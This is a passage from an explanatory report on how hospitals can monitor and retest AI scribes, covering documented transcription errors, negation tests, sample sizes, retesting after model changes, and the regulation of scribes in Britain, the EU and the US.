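Once clinicians are using a tool, a hospital can most easily measure how often they edit its drafts. In the 16-week Australian trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without changes. Those drafts may have been accurate, or the clinicians may have missed errors, so a hospital still needs people to check a sample of accepted summaries against their sources.

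Patients' reports can also reveal errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 31 August 2026) describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients. In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the AI scribe dropped "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. In another, the scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

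The original source is more cautious than the headline. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (16 July 2026) is mainly about public opinion. YouGov polled 4,039 adults in April, and another 44 people chose to send in their experiences. Several of the 44 had noticed errors that a health professional had missed, including a wrong diagnosis. These accounts can't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if the professional committed to checking its output.

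A hospital can turn a report like the demyelination case into a test. "Null" is an unusual way to write "no" in a clinical note, so the unfamiliar wording could have caused the error. The tester would run the same input several times with each of "null demyelination", "no demyelination" and "demyelination". If the scribe drops the negation from "null demyelination" but keeps it in "no demyelination", the wording is the likely cause.

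Monitoring by random sample is slow to detect changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 5%, a hospital would need nearly 600 notes from before the change and as many from after. Running the same fixed set of notes through the old and new versions of the tool is much more efficient, because the patients and wording stay the same. But a fixed set can't reveal that clinicians have started to write differently, so the hospital also needs some recent notes.

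Different changes call for different retests:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The fixed set, the challenge test set and a sample of recent notes |
| New prompt or output template | The same as for a new model |
| Redesigned note template | New notes from that template, and new challenge cases based on it |
| New department or type of note | A sample of those notes, before the department starts using the tool |
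| New connection to the record system | The fixed set, to check that the same notes still reach the model |

Changing the model can greatly affect a tool's accuracy. With the same prompt and the same 200 synthetic notes, Saha and Edgcomb found that accuracy at detecting suicidal thoughts or self-injury rose from 65.0% with Llama 3.2 to 97.5% with the much larger Llama 3.3. But an update can also make a tool worse on some notes while raising its average accuracy. Saha and Edgcomb advise rechecking known problem cases after every change.

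A hospital needs to know when the tool has changed so it can retest. The purchase contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the model or prompt and to let the hospital run both versions before the switch. The hospital can also run a few challenge cases automatically every week. If several results change at once without an announcement, it should ask the vendor what happened.

### What regulators and health services require

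The rules for scribes in Great Britain changed in 2026. On 29 July, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published *Ambient voice technology enabled products* to clarify which scribes count as devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals that the head of the MHRA also signed, sets out the position. A product is a medical device if it is intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to carry out clinical actions automatically. Some products intended only to transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

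The MHRA's decision was controversial. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that scribes do more than transcribe, because they use generative AI to interpret and prioritise what people say. The college also notes that suppliers previously had to register their product as a Class I medical device to join the NHS list of scribe suppliers. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. England's health safety investigator has since begun investigating scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

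Hospitals in England have duties whether or not a scribe is a medical device. Under the third version of its guidance, NHS England expects them to:

- appoint a clinical safety officer and complete the documents for DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that use health software, including a safety case and a log of hazards
- obtain the supplier's own safety documents
- make sure that users review and approve the outputs
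- audit the notes, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer
- limit pilots to four months
- report safety concerns through the national incident system, and problems with medical devices to the MHRA.

The July letter adds that contracts should give hospitals the right to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model. A hospital therefore has good grounds to ask for the notice and side-by-side testing described above.

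*AI in NHS care* (Healthwatch North Yorkshire, 2026) reports that NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, which started with 19 companies in January 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so a place on the registry is no substitute for a local test.

The guidance warns about abbreviations, missing information, and hypothetical statements that a scribe might record as confirmed diagnoses, but neither it nor the letter calls for a test in which the wording changes. A hospital could add template reliance to its hazard log and use invariance and content-change test results as evidence in its safety case. Because a pilot can last only four months, it makes sense to finish the template list, challenge cases and fact lists before it begins.

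In the European Union, whether a product is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. Mehri and colleagues state that Epic's drafter is not a medical device under European rules, because the hospital used it to support documentation and not to decide on diagnosis or treatment. This is the researchers' interpretation, not a regulator's ruling, and it may not apply to a product that also suggests diagnoses.

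In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some patient-record software from the legal definition of a medical device. That exemption doesn't cover software intended to interpret records for diagnosis or treatment, so a summariser's legal status can depend on what it does with a record. Even if a product is exempt from device rules, the hospital may still have other duties. American and European hospitals should ask their regulators whether they expect any test of wording.
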